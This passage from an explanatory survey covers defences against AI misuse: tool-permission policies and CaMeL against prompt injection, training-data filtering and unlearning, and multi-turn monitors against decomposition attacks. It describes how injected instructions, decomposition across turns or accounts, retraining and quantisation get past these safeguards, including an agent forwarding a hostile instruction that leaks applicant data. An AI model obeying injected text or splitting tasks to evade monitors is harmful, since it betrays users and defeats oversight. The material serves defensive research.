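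These tests approved every policy expansion automatically to simulate a careless user. The low attack success rates therefore show that the model drafted good policies, but they do not measure the protection that approval adds. When a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion, no attack on *AgentDojo* succeeded. When the initial policy stayed fixed for the whole task, 2.5% of attacks succeeded.

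Strict limits are hardest to apply when the agent learns a task's steps only as it works. Suppose a user asks the agent to do whatever Alice's latest email says, and Alice wants a summary posted on Slack. The initial policy cannot allow the Slack message, because the agent has not yet read the email. The task fails if the service rejects every expansion of the policy, but if it accepts them all, an attacker's instruction in another email can gain permission the same way Alice's does.

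### Separating the plan from untrusted text

An agent can avoid some of these decisions by choosing its actions before it reads anything untrusted. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend that untrusted text be unable to trigger any consequential action once an agent has read it. They describe six designs that work towards this, all of which make the agent somewhat less flexible.

| Design | How it works | What an attacker may still do | What users lose |
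|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Trigger a listed action through the user's own prompt | Any action the developer did not list |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before reading outside text | Change the content of a planned email | Tasks where one result determines the next tool |
| Map-reduce | Separate copies of a model each read one document and return a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get that document misclassified | Tasks that require reading documents together |
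| Dual LLM | One model uses tools without reading outside text, and another reads the text without using tools | Distort the text that the second model produces | Tasks where outside text supplies new instructions |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program that uses tools and sends outside text to a model without any | Change the data that passes through the program | Steps that the program did not anticipate |
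| Context minimisation | The service removes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Influence the search made before the removal | Replies that respond to the user's exact wording |

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues assess these losses only qualitatively. CaMeL, a more developed system that Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2025, uses the "code, then execute" design. Willison (2025) welcomed it in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, after two and a half years of what he considered alarmingly little progress.

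Suppose a user asks CaMeL to send today's schedule to their boss. A planning model receives this request and descriptions of the available tools, but not the calendar. It writes a short program that reads the calendar, has a second model format the entries, and emails the result to the boss. If a calendar entry contains a hostile instruction, only the second model reads it, and that model has no tools. The instruction might distort the emailed schedule, but it can't add a recipient.

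CaMeL can also track where each piece of data came from and check a security policy before every tool call. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) explains that this can prevent a leak even when an attacker changes a recipient's address. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts this with a sandbox, a closed environment that restricts which channels a program can use. If the sandbox permits email, an injected instruction can still make the program send private data in a plausible message.

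For the inbox summary, CaMeL's program would fetch the unread messages, summarise them and show the result. It would contain no step that sends anything, so the hidden text could not produce an email for the user to approve.

### What CaMeL costs

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks on *AgentDojo* while keeping task performance comparable. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) later found a larger loss on more complicated work, using 112 multi-step professional tasks in which one agent delegates to four others. Giving each agent its own CaMeL protection lowered task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

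Some of the difficulty arises because CaMeL's planning model has to write code for tool output it has not seen, while an ordinary agent can look at the output before deciding how to use it. The system needed descriptions of each tool's output format before it worked reasonably well.

They then measured security on a version of *AgentDojo* adapted for several agents, with 949 attacks on each model.

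| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded with CaMeL on each agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% |

CaMeL is most valuable against attacks that no benchmark contains. In this benchmark, the two strongest models already resisted almost every attack, so CaMeL had little left to prevent, and a 13-point loss of task success may seem too large to a provider that uses them. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution, however, that attackers who adapt to their target might do better than the benchmark suggests. They cite a large study in which such attackers had some success against every leading model tested.

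The few attacks that succeeded despite CaMeL exploited the way agents pass messages to each other. In one demonstration, a user asked the agents to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The applicant database contained a hostile instruction. The coordinating agent followed its plan correctly, but copied the instruction into its message to the agent that sends notifications. That agent treated the whole message as a trusted request, so it also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

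The researchers prove that this weakness is general. Under mild assumptions about the tasks users can request, a system of two or more agents loses CaMeL's guarantee if any tool returns untrusted data and agents treat each other's messages as trusted instructions. They fix this by sending instructions and data through separate channels, so that the receiving agent's planning model never reads the data. With this change, no attack in the benchmark succeeded, but the success rate on the professional tasks fell by a further 3.2 points on average.

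### Approval fatigue and missed hazards

Many tool limits rely on a person to approve unusual or sensitive actions. If an assistant asks for approval 40 times a day and one request in 2,000 is hostile, the user would see a hostile request about once every 50 days. After approving roughly 2,000 harmless requests, the user might well approve the hostile one without reading it.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions, though they do not measure how often this happens. A careful user can also miss an attack, since the assistant might hide private data in an ordinary-looking reply using characters that don't appear on screen. Reviewing a message is harder on a voice device, and someone without technical knowledge may be unable to judge a computer command.

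A service could ask users for approval less often by exempting actions that seem safe, such as emails to colleagues. That would keep data inside the organisation, but an attacker could use the exemption to ask a colleague to ignore a security alert. Progent takes a more careful approach and applies a policy change without asking if the change only narrows permissions. On *AgentDojo*, 6% of policy updates needed approval, but this figure doesn't show how many interruptions a user would face in a day.

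A policy can also miss a hazard, even if software enforces it perfectly. For example, a file assistant that may only find and move files could move a confidential file to a public network drive. Most of the attacks that got past Progent on ASB used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of tools the task needed. Shi and colleagues think that even a person would struggle to identify the attack tools without knowing in advance which tools to trust. They reduced the attack success rate to zero by writing rules with that knowledge, but *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that people easily make mistakes when they write policies by hand.

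Some attacks need only actions that the policy allows. If a user asks an agent to buy a toaster, an attacker might use a product page to persuade the agent to choose the attacker's model. Shi and colleagues place such attacks outside Progent's scope.

### When the user is the attacker

Much of this protection disappears when the user wants harmful help. Progent drafts its policy and CaMeL writes its plan from the user's request, so a malicious user can ask for the actions they want. Approval also fails, because the attacker is the person approving the action. Personal users can turn Lockdown Mode off for a single chat. Meta states that its rule is not sufficient protection against "attacker uplift", the extra ability an attacker gains from using an agent.

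Limits on tools still work when the user cannot change them. Progent lets an organisation set fixed rules that override the policy for any particular task. An assistant that has only the user's access rights cannot retrieve another customer's records, whatever the user types. A service without network access cannot attack someone else's computer.

Limits on tools probably matter more in cybersecurity than in biology. A model that can run code against a live system can try an attack, read the error message and try again. Without that tool, the user has to run each version and report what happened, which takes time and some skill. In biology, the user already has to do the laboratory work, so removing the model's tools may make less difference. Providers can limit only the tools they control, though, and developers who use the model through an API can usually connect their own.

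Limiting a model's tools doesn't make the text of its replies safe, but a service can restrict the text too. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a chatbot that answers questions about medicines by displaying only the relevant parts of an official leaflet. Every sentence the user reads comes from the leaflet, so no prompt can make the chatbot explain how to produce a poison. A user could still manipulate the chatbot into leaving out a warning.

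This suits a service with one narrow purpose, but a general assistant has to write new text to be useful. If C is an explanation of a laboratory problem, a model that learned the answer in training can provide it even when every tool is switched off.

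## Can dangerous knowledge be kept out of the model?

A developer could try to prevent the model from learning dangerous knowledge. Users cannot extract knowledge that the weights do not contain, however long the conversation, and nobody has to recognise a dangerous request. Unlike a classifier or a system prompt, this limit would also remain in place after the weights are released.

Dangerous knowledge can be kept out of a model only if developers find the dangerous material among hundreds of millions of documents and the model has no other way to get the knowledge.

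### Filtering whole documents

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch, some on filtered text and one on unfiltered text. Each had 6.9 billion parameters (weights) and was trained on 550 billion tokens (short pieces of text).

The filter had two stages. First, the researchers used another language model to extract 6,178 technical terms from about 15,000 papers on dual-use biology. Simple software then flagged every document that contained at least two of these terms, about 8% of the main collection. In the second stage, a small classifier selected which flagged documents to discard. Together, the two stages added less than 1% to the computation used for training.

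The list caught 98% of the relevant documents in a test, but only 44% of the documents it flagged in a varied sample were relevant. One version of the filter still skipped the classifier and discarded everything the list flagged. Another used the classifier only in the final phase of training, which contained more scientific text.

The researchers measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of dual-use biology that stands in for more dangerous knowledge. Guessing at random scores 25%, but always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. They therefore removed the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model scores each answer without seeing the others.

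| Test | No filter | Word list only | Word list, with classifier in the final phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-use biology, multiple choice | 42.97% | 35.37% | 33.99% |
| Dual-use biology, answers scored separately | 36.34% | 24.44% | 26.77% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 44.92% | 43.21% | 44.82% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.05% | 55.53% | 57.88% |

When the answers were scored separately, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. On multiple-choice questions, they kept roughly half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing, perhaps because they had learned general tricks for such questions. Filtering barely changed general ability. But the unfiltered model also lacked expert knowledge, so the study is weaker evidence of what filtering would do to a model that would otherwise know the subject well.

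The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material, using about 300 million tokens of text on dual-use biology. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this retraining, while earlier safeguards typically failed within a few hundred. Each attempt took about 17 hours on two chips, so a lack of computing power would not stop an attacker, but a lack of good training text might. The WMDP collection and its tests cost over $200,000 to make, and O'Brien and colleagues expect genuinely hazardous material to be harder to assemble.

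Users of a hosted service normally cannot retrain the model, so for such a service these results matter mainly as evidence that filtering removes knowledge instead of suppressing it.

### Filtering single tokens

An article about indoor farming may contain one sentence about pathogens, and a filter that works on whole documents must either discard the entire article or keep that sentence. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, instead used a classifier to mark individual tokens. During training, they either ignored the model's predictions for the marked tokens or replaced those tokens with a blank.

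Models large enough to show dangerous capabilities were too expensive for one study, so it tested whether filtering could remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. With medical tokens replaced in its training data, the largest model, at 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. With whole documents filtered out instead, the figure was about 1/30. The token-filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams and slightly worse than unfiltered models on biology, with no loss in other subjects.

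A model that lacks knowledge of a subject may still answer questions about it. One filtered model wrote that dry lips can be a symptom of cancer. Developers would therefore want to teach such a model to refuse as well. After the same refusal training, the model with blanked-out tokens refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing harmless requests more often. This contradicts some earlier work, which suggested that a model has to know a subject to recognise it. The model trained on filtered documents, however, refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

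### Confining knowledge to removable parts

Filtering dangerous material out of the training data leaves vaccine researchers, like everyone else, with a model that lacks that knowledge, unless the developer pays to train a second one. Gradient routing avoids this by training one model on all the data while directing what it learns from the dangerous material into weights that the developer can later delete.

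In ordinary training, a model predicts the next token and software measures the error. It then calculates a gradient for each weight, which indicates how the error would change if that weight changed slightly, and adjusts all the weights to reduce the error. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, changed this procedure to remove biology from a small model trained on Wikipedia:

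1. They reserved roughly 2–3% of the units in each layer of the network for biology.
2. When the model read text labelled as biology, the software set the gradients of all the other weights to zero, so only the reserved weights changed.
3. When it read text labelled as something else, the software switched the reserved units off, so the rest of the network learned to work without them.
4. Text with no clear label changed the whole network in the normal way.
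5. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

Most of the unlabelled biology in the fourth step still ended up in the reserved units, because once those units have specialised, biology text changes them more than it changes the rest of the model. In a separate test with English and Spanish stories, the researchers left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved units, the model's Spanish was about as good as an ordinary model's would be after training on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. A filter that missed the same text would have left all of it in the training data. The method needed about 5% more computing power to reach the same general ability.

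*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 800 million parameters and four removable modules, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. A service could switch on a different combination for each customer. The results were close to those of five separately filtered models, but training took only as much compute as training one of them. The pattern held in models with up to 5 billion parameters.

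When the researchers labelled only half the data, the modules removed more knowledge than filtering did. With the module for a subject switched off, the model predicted text on that subject as well as an ordinary model that had completed 60% of its training. A model trained on filtered data did as well as one that had completed 85%. The 60% figure looks high partly because much of a small model's performance comes from general language ability. The researchers have not tested whether the separation survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

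### Unlearning, and why the knowledge comes back

Developers must choose these methods before training begins, but they can apply unlearning to a finished model. RMU, one of the strongest unlearning methods, retrains the model so that its internal numbers are scrambled when it processes hazardous text but stay much the same for other text. However, the knowledge may still be in the weights.

Retraining can quickly restore knowledge that a model has unlearned. In the Wikipedia experiment, a model that had unlearned biology with RMU regained it in 50 steps. The model trained with gradient routing needed 350 steps, as many as a model trained without biology or its neighbouring sciences. An attacker may not even need hazardous text for the retraining. O'Brien and colleagues retrained their models on ordinary Wikipedia articles and found that circuit breakers, the safeguard that Crescendo attacks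 often defeated, rapidly stopped working. The scores of the models trained on filtered data did not change.

Compression can also bring knowledge back. Providers often store a model's weights with fewer digits to save memory. In *DurableUn*, Khan and Sohel (2026) tested seven unlearning methods on a Llama model and found that storing the weights in 4 bits restored forgotten content, but storing them in 8 bits did not. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) explains that unlearning makes small changes to the weights, which rounding erases. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.42 to 0.44, for example, rounding to one decimal place turns both values into 0.4. A model that passes a safety test can therefore regain the knowledge when the provider compresses the model for release.

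In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to add removable parts to models that had already been trained. Their method, REX, works on models that divide much of the network into "experts" and use only a few of them for each token. It adds new experts, trains them on hazardous text while the original experts train on general text, and then deletes the new ones. A light round of RMU afterwards reduces the hazardous knowledge that remains. The table gives scores on the full WMDP-Bio test before and after further training on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions.

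| Model | Original score | RMU, before and after | REX, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 83.2% | 44.1% → 78.3% | 32.4% → 42.8% |
| Intern-S2 | 83.4% | 37.4% → 82.0% | 29.6% → 55.0% |
| Gemma 4 | 78.9% | 29.2% → 60.8% | 33.6% → 41.3% |

REX looks much more durable, but the comparison favours it. Jin and colleagues put the removable experts back for the further training and deleted them again afterwards, so those experts could absorb whatever hazardous knowledge returned. The RMU models had no such part to delete. The results show that a developer can keep improving a model without restoring most of the knowledge, but not how well the released model would resist retraining on hazardous text by an outsider, who does not have the deleted experts.

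### Supplying the knowledge in the conversation

The main objection to all these methods is that a user can put the missing knowledge into the context window. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. Although filtering had removed facts from the models' weights, the models did well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Shilov and colleagues expect gradient routing to have the same weakness.

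In the A, B, C example, a user who has a paper explaining C can paste it into the conversation. If the model has a search tool, the user does not need to know which paper to look for. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists retrieval tools as a limit on what training alone can guarantee. Developers are making models better at using these tools, and *Search From the Start* (2026) describes a model trained from the beginning to fill gaps in its knowledge by searching.

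O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person with a search tool could find the same page without the model, so the model would add little. This is a good answer when the page states what the user wants to know, but a weaker one when the user needs help choosing between papers, understanding them or working out why an experiment failed. A capable model may be most useful to an amateur for these tasks.

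Circuit breakers covered part of this gap. Models that had them often failed the questions even when given the abstract, and combining them with filtering gave the best protection overall. No combination withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the abstract. A provider that hosts the model can prevent retraining, but the study used single questions, so it did not test filtering plus circuit breakers against a multi-turn attack. The provider could also turn off search or restrict the sites it covers, though neither stops a user from pasting text.

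A capable model might also work out the missing facts from permitted ones, though there is much less evidence about this. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some French from stray phrases in English documents. They warn that much larger models might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses, even though filtering became more effective as models grew in their experiments. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) treats as an open question whether dangerous capabilities can emerge from harmless data that passes a filter.

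The risk that a model will deduce knowledge left out of its training data probably varies by subject. The OpenAI model that disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture reached a result that was not in its training data, but mathematics can be done by reasoning alone. People usually have to measure how a particular virus behaves, so a model that has never read the measurements may have no way to deduce that behavior.

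### Facts, skills and neighbouring science

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise facts because those facts appear in only a small share of the training documents. General tendencies, such as rudeness or willingness to comply with harmful requests, do not depend on particular facts. When other researchers filtered out toxic text, the resulting models were sometimes easier to jailbreak.

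Programming is a poor candidate for the same reason. Finding a flaw to exploit takes much the same skill as finding one to fix, and a model can learn that skill from ordinary code. Roland and colleagues concede that clean separation may be impossible when a dangerous capability overlaps heavily with a useful one. They were able to isolate Lisp because it is a rare language whose files are easy to label, but there is no similar label for code that is useful to an attacker.

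REX lowered Qwen3.5's score on WMDP's cybersecurity questions from 57.6% to 28.2%, close to chance, while its general knowledge score fell by less than two points. However, those questions are multiple-choice, and a model that fails them might still find a flaw in a program it is shown. REX also lowered Gemma 4's score on a test of school mathematics from 71.4% to 53.6%, although further training brought it back to 69.9%.

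When dangerous biology is removed from a model, most of the other knowledge lost is in neighbouring subjects. Biology and health make up 15% of the questions in the general knowledge test that Jin and colleagues used, but accounted for 57–75% of the drop in score after REX removed dual-use biology. The word list in *Deep Ignorance* included "bioinformatics" and "microcephaly", a birth defect, so it could easily flag documents that a doctor would want a model to be trained on. Developers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen, so they would lose help with the central part of their work.

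A developer that filters out too much would have to train the missing material back in. Rathi and Radford found that this should be reasonably efficient for the developer but still expensive for an attacker.

### Whether developers filter their deployed models

Leading developers say they filter training data for harmful content. O'Brien and colleagues cite statements by OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, including Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. None of the developers they cite gave precise details of what it removed, how much, or how it checked the result. A year later, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* found that the documents published with models still often omitted the amount of data filtered.

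Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* reports that the company used "several data cleaning and filtering methods" for Claude Sonnet 5.5, including deduplication and classification. The classification could have filtered for hazardous material or only for quality. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes an experiment in which the company used a small classifier to scan an entire training collection for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained pairs of models to measure the effect of removing it. The experiment does not establish that Anthropic filters the training data for its products the same way.

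The clearest case is Evo 2, a specialised model that works with genetic sequences instead of ordinary language. Its developers deliberately excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms from its training data, according to *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025). Retraining Evo 2 on the excluded sequences can restore some dual-use capabilities. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that nobody knows how well the model would have performed without the filter, so the filter's effect is hard to judge.

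Anthropic released Sonnet 5.5 with the same protections against chemical and biological misuse as Claude Opus 5, so it did not rely only on whatever it had removed from the training data.

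## Can a monitor stop a task that is spread over many turns or accounts?

Someone can split a task into questions that are each acceptable alone and, if the model can answer them, collect all the answers. To prevent this, a provider can use a stateful monitor, which judges each request together with earlier ones. The monitor needs a record of the earlier requests and a way to tell that they came from the same person, and it has both within a single conversation.

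### Finding the reply that completes the task

In *One Turn Too Late*, Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026) present a monitor called TurnGate that looks for the first reply that would give the user everything needed for a harmful task. TurnGate reads each reply before the user sees it, together with the new question and the rest of the conversation, and then either lets the reply through or replaces it with a refusal.

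The researchers want to find what they call the closure turn, the earliest turn at which the conversation, including the model's upcoming reply, contains enough information for a capable person to carry out the harmful goal. Blocking after that turn is too late, and blocking before it may interrupt someone with a harmless purpose.

In the A, B, C example, TurnGate should allow the answers on A and B and block the answer on C. If the user asks in another order, it should block whichever answer comes last. It should allow the answer on C if the model's draft gives only general background, because the task would still be incomplete. A monitor that reads only the user's questions cannot distinguish that draft from one that would complete the task. But TurnGate could also block the answer on C for a technician who asked about A and B for ordinary reasons, because the conversation may look the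 same as a malicious user's.

To train TurnGate, the researchers needed conversations with a known closure turn. They took 400 harmful requests, half about chemistry and half about cybersecurity, and had an automated attacker pursue each one by asking a commercial model innocent-looking questions. After each reply, an evaluator assessed whether the conversation now contained enough information to carry out the request. If it did, the attacker stopped and the software recorded that turn as the closure turn. Twenty runs per request produced 8,000 harmful conversations. The researchers made another 8,000 from harmless requests that used similar technical vocabulary. The accuracy of the recorded closure turns depends on how well the evaluator judged what was sufficient, which can be difficult even for an expert.

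They then trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to label each turn, and refined it with rewards for letting safe replies through and for blocking at exactly the closure turn. They penalized it for blocking too early, too late or in a harmless conversation.

| Monitor | Harmless conversations left alone | Harmful ones blocked at the closure turn | Harmful ones blocked earlier | Harmful ones missed |
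|---|---|---|---|---|
| TurnGate | 83.4% | 41.4% | 40.9% | 17.7% |
| Same small model, trained with one label per conversation | 60.9% | 28.2% | 62.9% | 8.9% |
| GPT-5.2, reading only the user's questions | 64.8% | 29.2% | 29.6% | 41.2% |
| GPT-5.2, reading the replies as well | 82.6% | 13.9% | 7.3% | 78.7% |
| Llama Guard, a standard safety classifier | 99.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 99.8% |

TurnGate stopped about 82% of the harmful conversations in time, though in half of those cases it acted before the closure turn. It also interrupted 16.6% of the harmless ones. That rate should be lower in ordinary traffic, because the researchers chose harmless conversations that resembled attacks, but chemists and security engineers have conversations like these every day.

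Separate monitors for each subject did better. A version trained and tested only on chemistry interrupted 2.6% of harmless conversations and missed 11.8% of harmful ones. The cybersecurity version interrupted 7.1% and missed 20.8%. But the chemistry version missed 50.3% of harmful cybersecurity conversations, and the cybersecurity version missed 41.2% of harmful chemistry ones. A provider would probably need new training data for each subject it wanted to monitor, including biology, which the dataset does not cover.

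Shen and colleagues also tested TurnGate against an attacker that could change its approach after a refusal. The attacker succeeded on 26% of tasks with five attempts and just under 68% with 25. TurnGate still did better than the other monitors in the comparison, but the attacker's higher success rate with more attempts is another reason to count refusals in a record that users cannot erase.

### Adding up risk over a conversation

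Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *THRD*, avoid the need for training data by prompting an existing model to assess the conversation at each turn. Their system, THRD, turns the assessments into a score:

score = R + (1 − (R − 1)/4) × H, where H = √(αh² + βr²)

R is the model's rating of the new request, from 1 for the lowest risk to 5 for the highest. H represents evidence from earlier turns. The value of h is a fixed positive number if the previous check of the conversation's history found signs of malicious intent, and zero otherwise. The value of r depends in the same way on whether the previous reply might help someone cause harm. α and β weight the two checks. The bracket shrinks from 1 to 0 as R rises, because a request that already rates 5 needs no further evidence. If the score has not fallen over three turns, THRD adds a fixed penalty.

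The model answers normally if the score is 2.0 or less, and answers under extra safety instructions if the score is between 2.0 and 3.5. If the score is above 3.5, the model refuses the request and everything else in that conversation.

Suppose, with invented settings, that h and r are each 2 when a check raises a concern, α and β are both 0.5, and the penalty is 0.5. The request for A rates 1 and the request for B rates 2. Nothing has raised a concern yet, so the model answers both normally. After B, both checks raise concerns, and H becomes 2. The request for C rates only 2 alone, but its score is 2 + 0.75 × 2, or 3.5. The scores have risen over three turns, so the penalty is added, bringing C's score to 4.0, and the model refuses.

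In tests on Llama-3-8B, THRD lowered the success rate of a strong multi-turn attack from 86.7% to 1.6%. Without its history check, THRD lowered it only to 26.1%. Refusals of harmless questions rose from 16.0% to 18.8%, mostly because the rating step reacted to single words, such as "kill" in a question about stopping a computer process.

The test for wrongful refusals used single questions, so it did not measure how legitimate users are affected when one false alarm ends their conversation. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that permanent refusal may be too strict for a general service. Removing permanent refusal raised the attack success rate only to 5.2%, so such a service could do without it and keep most of the protection. Delay may be a bigger obstacle, because the checks took about 15 to 22 seconds per turn on a single graphics card.

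THRD also checks each reply only after the user has received it. The check can make a refusal on the next turn more likely, but unlike TurnGate, THRD cannot hold back a reply that completes the task.

A detector that appeared in June 2026 saves time by condensing each turn into a compact representation and analysing those instead of rereading the whole conversation. On a benchmark of 14,038 conversations, it reached an F1 score of 0.94, about 0.07 higher than Claude Opus 4.7, and had half its false positive rate. F1 combines the share of attacks a detector catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. This result is hard to compare with TurnGate's because the detector classifies whole conversations, and the score does not measure whether a warning would have come before the harmful reply.

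### Warnings that come too early

Timing matters most when the model is an agent that can act. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) collects about 6,200 records of agents at work and marks a "harm window" in the harmful ones. The window opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes when it carries out the attacker's overall goal. The attacker is the user in a decomposition attack and an outsider in a prompt injection. In one example, at message 25 the agent commits to sending a phishing email, and at message 68 it sends the stolen data to the attacker. A warning at message 1 would be premature, and one at message 71 would be too late.

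Each monitor could flag up to 10% of harmless records. One monitor that read the whole history flagged 95.6% of the decomposition attacks, but at best it gave its first warning inside the window in 16.6% of them. A version that judged the agent's actions instead of the overall conversation did so in 43.3%, and the best monitor did so in 49.5%. Nearly all the other warnings came before the window.

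An early warning can be correct. Pramod and colleagues examined 21 early warnings and found that many pointed to preparatory steps, while only one came before any harmful content. A provider may well want to stop an attack during its preparation, but legitimate users take many of the same steps.

On most of the models tested, monitors that judged actions also flagged 28–48% of records in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. If a provider suspends accounts because of these flags, it may punish people for requests that its own model had already refused.

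### How permitted answers become a forbidden result

A user who opens a new conversation for each piece of a task avoids any monitor that reads only one conversation. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, argued that a filter on a model's output cannot prevent this, however accurate it is. They describe a forbidden text as permitted pieces plus a structure for combining them. Ransomware, for example, encrypts a victim's files and demands payment, but many of its functions also appear in ordinary programs. A filter can be right to approve each function, and the user can still combine them into ransomware.

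Even if a service allows only two different replies, a user could in principle have one stand for 0 and the other for 1 and, over many conversations, recover any text the model can write. This works only if the model follows complicated instructions exactly and the service does not block those instructions.

Glukhov and colleagues also point out that splitting up a task works only if the user knows which pieces to ask for and how to combine them. Any model will supply the letters that make up a forbidden text, for example, but only someone who already knows the text can put them in the right order. They conclude that the practical danger varies from case to case.

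The caveat probably matters more in biology than in cybersecurity. A programmer can run the assembled program and see whether it works, while someone in a laboratory may have no quick way to find out which step went wrong.

### Watching an account

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, tested how much an attacker gains from decomposition. Many existing safety tests were unsuitable because a weak model without safeguards could already answer the questions. The researchers therefore measured uplift:

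uplift = success rate with the strong model's help − success rate of the weak model alone

They had a language model rewrite questions from WMDP, the test of dual-use knowledge, to make them more dangerous. They kept a question only if several capable models agreed on the answer, safety-trained Claude models refused it, and weak open models usually got it wrong. This left 50 biology questions and some on cybersecurity, out of 4,800 candidates.

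GPT-5 answered only 1.3% of the biology questions correctly when asked directly, because it refused nearly all of them. The researchers then had a weak open model split each question into parts, ask GPT-5 each part and combine the answers. This raised the success rate to 50.6%, compared with 18.7% for the best other jailbreak. Decomposition made much less difference with OpenAI's o3-mini, which answered 77.7% of the questions correctly when asked directly and 81.2% with the attack. The questions were multiple-choice, so some correct answers were probably lucky guesses, and choosing a correct answer is much easier than completing a dangerous project.

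The parts were also hard to detect one at a time. Even after training on examples of these attacks, Llama Guard had an AUC of 0.76 on the parts of decomposed questions, compared with 0.89 on ordinary jailbreaks. The AUC is the probability that a detector rates a random harmful item as more suspicious than a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

Brown and colleagues tried to identify harmful users instead of harmful requests. A monitor that reads only a user's most recent requests is easy to build, but an earlier harmful request is no longer included once enough harmless ones follow. Their alternative keeps up to 30 of the user's most suspicious requests, however old, and gives them to a language model to judge together. In tests with histories of 10 to 400 requests, this method raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86 with Llama-3-70B, but only from 0.76 to 0.79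 with the trained Llama Guard. Large numbers of harmless requests still led to many more false alarms.

Monitoring each account separately works only if a user makes all their requests from one account. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) presents a monitor that looks for related activity across accounts. It groups similar records as they arrive and sends only the rare suspicious groups to a language model for review, so most users experience almost no delay. In cybersecurity tests, it caught more attacks, and caught them earlier, than a comparable monitor without shared records. Determined attackers could still disguise their activity and complete part of a task.

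### Accounts the service cannot link

Suppose three new accounts ask for A, B and C on the same afternoon. They might belong to a student, a technician and a hobbyist who have never met, or to one person who will combine the answers. If the messages, times and account details are the same in both cases, any monitor must treat them the same way. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* and show that further analysis of the messages cannot help. For example, the model's internal numbers depend on the same messages, so they add no information about who will share the answers.

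A provider can still block some of these requests, knowing that it will sometimes block the wrong person. The theorem gives the lowest attack success rate that any monitor can achieve for a given number of such mistakes, if the attacker has one attempt at each piece:

minimum attack success = max(0, 1 − B/D)

B is the average number of legitimate requests for these pieces that the monitor blocks during one attack. The monitor can prevent a forbidden task by withholding just one of its pieces, and it blocks the fewest legitimate requests by withholding the piece with the fewest such requests. D is the number of legitimate requests for that piece, summed over all the tasks the provider wants to prevent.

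For example, suppose the A, B, C task is the only one the provider wants to prevent, and that legitimate users send 40 requests for A, 25 for B and 10 for C. The smallest count is 10, so D is 10. Blocking every request for C stops the attack but also blocks 10 legitimate requests. If the provider will accept blocking only two legitimate requests on average, the minimum attack success rate is 1 − 2/10, or 80%.

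The best monitor reaches this rate by blocking all requests for C during 20% of attacks, chosen at random, and none during the rest. It cannot do better because the attacker's request looks like the other requests for C, so any rule that blocks the attacker 20% of the time must also block legitimate requests for C 20% of the time on average.

The theorem has several assumptions:

- The attacker makes one attempt at each piece and plans every request in advance.
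- The pieces are the only way to complete the task.
- Each legitimate request counts towards only one piece of one task.
- Nothing the monitor can see distinguishes the attacker's request from legitimate requests for the same piece.
- The monitor makes one random choice per attack and knows which piece of each task has the fewest legitimate requests.

The most important assumption is that the requests are indistinguishable. It is also the most likely to fail in practice, because real attackers make mistakes, such as wording several requests in the same unusual way. The theorem also makes the monitor's job easier by assuming that the provider has a complete list of forbidden tasks and knows exactly which piece each request would supply. If one piece serves several tasks, the monitor can do better than the formula, because withholding that piece prevents all of them.

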